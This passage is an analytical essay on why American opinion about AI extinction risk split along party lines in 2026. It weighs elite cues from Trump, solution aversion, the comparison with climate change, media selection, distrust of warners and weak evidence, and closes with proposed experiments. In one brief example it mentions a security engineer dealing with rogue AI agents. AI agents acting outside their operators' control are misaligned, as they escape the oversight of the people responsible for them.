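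*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) surveyed 129 legislators from 44 US states in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied how AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It found broad support for AI policy in both parties. Neither party was yet identified with the issue, and lawmakers listened to academics whom both sides found credible. Agreement became harder as legislators moved from mild measures to stricter ones, lobbying became more coordinated, and AI became tied to subjects on which the parties already disagreed.

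This fits the idea that remedies divide people. However, only about 2% of the invited legislators took part, and the laws covered particular uses of AI, not extinction risk. A legislator who votes against a strict law may also believe the problem is real but think the law is bad.

### Signals from political leaders

Most voters don't have time to study AI, so many rely on politicians they trust. Political scientists call a signal from such a politician an elite cue. Before a leader takes a position on a new issue, the leader's supporters hold varied views on it. Afterwards, supporters who follow the news tend to shift their views towards the leader's, and opponents may shift theirs away because they dislike the leader. People can then guess someone's view of the issue from their party.

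Trump's September posts gave his supporters an unusually clear cue about which side people worried about AI were on. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Donors Turn on Trump Over Key Issue* notes that he blamed the "AI hoax" on Democrats, and Basu wrote that Trump was turning a complex debate into the "partisan grammar" of hoaxes and traitors. The cue was misleading, since Musk, one of Trump's own donors, had just backed Amodei.

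Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that Trump's December order had already clarified where the political factions stood. The order may have clarified their positions on regulation, but it apparently didn't persuade Republicans that AI was safe, since they were more worried than other voters in March. A leader can oppose a law without denying the danger it addresses. Trump's September posts were about the danger itself, so they are a likely cause of the shift between March and October, if that shift was real.

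There seems to be no published experiment on whether Trump's statements change beliefs about AI, but experiments on other subjects suggest that they could. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* summarises a randomised experiment by Politico and Public First. In it, the typical Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill that Trump endorsed, and endorsements from other Republican lawmakers had less effect. However, the experiment measured support for bills, and people may follow a leader more readily on taxes than on whether they are likely to die.

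New issues are probably easier to politicise than old ones. *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans' Political Beliefs*, a study from the Covid pandemic, found that dislike of the other party had little effect on people's views of issues that were already political, but more effect on their views of issues that had seemed neutral. The risk of extinction from AI was still a nearly neutral issue in early 2026, so an attack on one party over it could have had a large effect on people's views.

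A cue doesn't always work. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by May 2026. The gap for Anthropic was only 1 point in 2026, although the company had infuriated the Trump administration earlier that year by refusing to remove safeguards from its technology. Some Republican donors also objected to the hoax posts. One told Politico that AI might not kill everyone but "might kill vulnerable Republicans this year". He was worried about the election, and his remark doesn't show that he disagreed with Trump about the danger.

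### The comparison with climate change

Climate change did not begin as a party issue either. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised in his 1988 presidential campaign to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In the late 1990s, Gallup found Republicans and Democrats about equally likely to say that global warming had already begun. Ten years later the gap was more than 30 points. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* cites a later survey in which 75% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans worried about the risks of climate change, a gap of 39 points. The gap over extinction by AI in October 2026 was 16 points, less than half as wide.

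It is hard to tell whether elite cues divided Americans on climate, because the best-known advocate of action and the proposed remedy became prominent at the same time. The advocate was Al Gore, a Democratic vice president, whose administration helped negotiate the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. The protocol would have required the United States to cut its emissions. Republicans who became doubtful may have been reacting to Gore, to the prospect of costly rules, or to both.

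Other examples have the same problem. Outrage Overload's *A Surprising Kind of Polarization We Don't Talk About* illustrates solution aversion with childhood obesity, which it describes as a hard cause to oppose until Michelle Obama championed changes to school lunches. A Republican who then lost interest in the cause might have disliked either the new lunches or Michelle Obama.

The climate divide also grew even though some Republican leaders favored action. John McCain, the party's 2008 presidential candidate, campaigned for limits on greenhouse gas emissions. On AI, conservative voters currently hear from Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri as well as from Trump. Bannon's and Hawley's dissent may slow the sorting, but McCain's example suggests that a few dissenters will not prevent it if most of the party's leaders agree.

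### Two opinions in the news

In September 2026, Alex Kantrowitz of Big Technology complained that only two opinions about AI risk seemed to be "cutting through". One was that AI has a good chance of killing us all, and the other was that warnings about this are just marketing for AI companies.

News coverage could lead each camp to know the other mainly through its most extreme members, even if journalists don't mean to mislead anyone. A researcher who says that everyone may die makes a better headline than one who thinks the risk is small but worth some precautions. Social media may add to the effect if people mostly share posts that frighten or anger them.

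Kantrowitz was giving his impression of the debate and did not count articles or posts. No published study seems to measure how the news or social media covered extinction in 2026. The nearest evidence is a 2022 analysis of facial recognition coverage, cited by Jacobson and colleagues. In it, Shaikh and Moran found that left-leaning outlets were more likely to emphasise the technology's risks, while right-leaning outlets were more likely to promote its security benefits and warn about abuse by foreign authoritarian governments. Different audiences therefore read different things about the same technology, but this doesn't show that the coverage changed their minds.

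*The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews* models mathematically how such coverage could matter. In the model, persuasive messages make polarisation considerably worse when platforms direct them at receptive audiences. This shows that the mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is for AI.

If Kantrowitz is right about the coverage, most Americans were not persuaded by either of the two opinions. In the Politico poll that September, the most common answer was that AI posed a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The two opinions also don't match the two parties, since many people who call the warnings marketing are on the left. Selective coverage might explain why the loudest people sound so far apart, but it doesn't explain why Republicans and Democrats differ. It may have more effect on what people think their opponents believe. Someone who has heard only from Hubinger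 and Trump could easily assume that everyone who wants safety audits expects an apocalypse.

### Distrust of the people who warn

Two people can hear the same warning and revise their beliefs in opposite directions because they trust the speaker to different degrees. Suppose three people each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and the chief executive of an AI company then warns of one.

- Ana thinks he would be four times as likely to give this warning if the danger were real. Her estimate rises to about 17%.
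- Ben thinks he would say it either way, because it is good for business. His estimate stays at 5%.
- Carla thinks that someone with real evidence would publish it, so a bare warning is only half as likely if the danger is real. Her estimate falls to about 2.6%.

When a chief executive warns about AI risk, two people can reason correctly from the warning and still reach different conclusions because they view the executive differently. If they hear many such warnings from people they regard as they do the executive, their beliefs will move further apart.

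*Bayes Factor vs. Posterior Predictive Model Assessment* describes an experiment by Cook and Lewandowsky that produced something like Carla's reaction. After seeing scientific information about global warming, liberals believed in climate change more strongly, while conservatives disbelieved in it more strongly. The proposed explanation is that the conservatives thought the information was fraudulent and took the supposed fraud as a sign that the real evidence was poor. Sacks's talk of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" encourages people to treat AI warnings the same way.

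People also use politics to judge expertise. In an experiment reported in *Epistemic spillovers*, participants sorted geometric shapes and could choose whose advice to hear. They preferred people who shared their political views to people who were better at the task. If people do this when sorting shapes, they will probably do it when judging AI risk once they associate the warnings with a party. A Republican who thinks of the worried researchers as Democrats may discount the researchers' knowledge of computers.

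However, distrust of AI companies can't by itself explain the gap between the parties, because both distrust them. In a December 2025 poll for Demand Progress, which campaigns for AI regulation, only 8% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to put enough priority on safety, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*.

Distrust of AI executives doesn't usually lead people to reject warnings about AI risk. Quinnipiac's September figures imply that at least 47% of Americans both distrust the leaders of AI companies and worry that AI could threaten human survival. Someone who thinks executives are reckless has good reason to fear what they build, whatever their motives for warning about it.

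People who also distrust the government may find Trump's reassurance no more convincing than Altman's warning, and some of them probably remain undecided. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who is mainly worried about his job. He brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill almost everyone, and said, "I don't know where it's going to land."

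*Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, comes close to testing whether people's views on AI depend on who is speaking. The institute is a conservative think tank that wants AI companies to be liable for harm. Voters in the survey agreed more strongly with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. But the three men said different things, so voters may have been responding to the statements rather than the speakers.

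### Weak evidence and different values

Perhaps people disagree about AI risk simply because the evidence is weak and they care about different things. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and even experts with no party line to follow give very different estimates of the risk. Two people with the same estimate may disagree about how much economic growth or personal freedom to give up for safety.

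*The preference for belief, issue polarization, and echo chambers* discusses an argument that even ideally rational people can become polarised if their past experiences lead them to different evidence. For example, a security engineer who spent July 2026 dealing with rogue AI agents would have good reason to worry, while a hospital manager who has waited two years for an AI system to work properly could reasonably doubt that machines will soon take over.

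Weak evidence explains why people disagree better than it explains why they divide by party. Security engineers and hospital managers vote for both parties, so weak evidence alone should produce worried and unworried people in each. To some extent it has, since in September 17% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

Party views of AI have changed faster than values usually do, so a direct link between conservative values and confidence in AI looks unlikely. Jacobson and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and Dafoe in which Democrats were more supportive of developing AI than Republicans were. By 2026 Republicans had the more favourable opinion of it. Different values could still explain the gap between the parties, because AI and its makers' relations with Washington changed a great deal in those seven years, and the same values might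 have led people to new conclusions.

For *Polarization over the Priority of Political Problems*, Lauderdale and Blumenau asked people in the United States and Britain to judge how bad each of 41 problems was for a person who had it, how severe it was for society, and how much priority the government should give it. According to PoliSciData, a political science website, Americans on the left and right largely agreed about how bad the problems were for individuals but disagreed about how severe they were for society and what government should do. The researchers did not find the same pattern in Britain. The American pattern fits the AI debate, where almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad and people argue about how likely it is and who should act. The contrast with Britain suggests that American politics adds to the division beyond the effects of the evidence and ordinary differences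 in values.

There is good evidence that people on both sides still respond to information. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* reports an experiment with 935 climate sceptics, most of whom read a newspaper article about climate change. Those who did became more convinced that the problem was urgent. The effect was modest, but it moved their views toward the evidence, unlike the reaction Cook and Lewandowsky found.

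In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, with 10,527 participants, people who learned how many scientists agree about climate change estimated the consensus much more accurately and became slightly more likely to believe in climate change. The message worked better on right-leaning people and on those who trusted climate scientists less. Campaigners can't honestly use this method for AI, because experts have not reached a comparable consensus on the risk of extinction from AI.

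Weak evidence is probably the main reason people disagree about extinction at all. Elite cues best fit the apparent shift between March and October, which was too fast for values to explain. Solution aversion has better experimental support than elite cues as a cause of belief change, but it doesn't easily explain the conservatives who were worried in March. The role of media selection is still mostly a guess. These causes can also reinforce one another, since people are more likely to rely on a leader, or on their feelings about a remedy, when the evidence is inconclusive.

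### Tests that would separate the explanations

Researchers could adapt an experiment from *Controversy matters* to study beliefs about AI risk. In the original, participants read an article by a fictional scientist about a danger such as flu or climate change. One version described only the danger, another added a proposal to warn the public, and a third called for compulsory measures. The original experiment was about the scientist's credibility, but the AI version could measure how far people believed in the danger.

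| Explanation | What researchers would vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Solution aversion | The remedy: none, voluntary safety work or a global authority | People who dislike global bodies doubt the danger more when they read about the global authority |
| Elite cues | Whether people also see a statement by Trump | His supporters move towards his view, and his opponents move away |
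| Media selection | Several weeks of news: a full range of experts or only the two extremes | People who see only the extremes move towards them |
| Distrust of the messenger | The speaker: a company head, an official or an independent scientist | Identical words have different effects |
| Weak evidence and different values | New evidence from a source that both parties trust | Both parties change their estimates in the same direction, but may still want different policies |

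Pollsters could run a cheaper test by repeating the Fox News question from March word for word. If Republicans are again more worried than other voters about AI taking control, the apparent reversal came from the wording of the October poll.

If Republicans are now less worried about AI, pollsters should check which of them changed their minds. If they were following political leaders, the shift should be largest among those who follow politics closely, because they are the most likely to have heard what Trump said. *Understanding factual belief polarization* found that educated and politically interested people were more polarised about global warming, but did not find this for immigration. Such people also read more about AI itself, so the test isn't perfect. It would be a better test if Trump changed his mind and called the danger real. If Republicans then became worried without any new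 evidence about AI, they would almost certainly be following him.
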